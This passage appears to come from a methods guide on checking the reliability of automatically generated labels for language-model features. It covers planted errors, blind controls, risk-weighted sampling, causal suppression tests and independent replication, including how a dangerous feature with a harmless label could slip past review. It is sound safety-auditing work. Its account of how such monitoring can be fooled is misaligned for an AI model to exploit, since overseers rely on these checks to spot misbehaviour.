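1. **Plant answers.** Mix labels that are known to be wrong into the reviewer's sample. These should include subtle mistakes, such as a correct label that someone has made slightly too broad. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, *s* is about 0.8, and a clean sample of 300 real labels limits the error rate to about 1.2% instead of 1%. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. For broader research claims, Bowkis and colleagues suggest finished projects whose results came out after the model's training, or questions that an expert can answer but the reviewer finds difficult.

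2. **Use blind controls.** Reviewers should see real labels, labels shuffled between features and some human-written labels without knowing which is which. If they approve 90% of the real labels and 80% of the shuffled ones, their approval contains little information. Reviewers also need the passages or images behind each label, including cases where the feature stays inactive.

3. **Sample according to risk.** Suppose a team can check 300 labels and has identified 1,000 features that might matter for safety. It could spend half its effort on those 1,000. If all 150 labels are correct, probably no more than about 18 of the 1,000 are wrong. The limit for the rest of the dictionary rises from 1% to 2%, which is a reasonable price. The team shouldn't choose the 1,000 by their labels alone, because a dangerous feature with a harmless label would escape. It can also look for features that activate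 during known misbehaviour or strongly affect risky outputs. To estimate the overall error rate, it then has to give each result a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with images.

4. **Test causes.** Before anyone uses a feature as a warning sign or to steer a model, they should predict what will happen when they suppress or amplify it. The prediction should name an outcome that would count against the label. For a feature labelled "flattery", suppressing it should reduce flattery more than suppressing a random feature of similar strength does. If it doesn't, the feature may only accompany flattery.

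5. **Have someone else repeat the work.** A second team should start from the subject model and its recorded activations, not from the first team's summary. It should use new passages and a different family of models for labelling and judging. Where the claim depends on a sparse autoencoder, it should also train a new one. The second team should commit to its own explanation before it reads the first, because a plausible answer can influence which experiments people think of running. Repeating everything would be expensive, so this step is best kept for the few claims that would change a decision about releasing or using a model.
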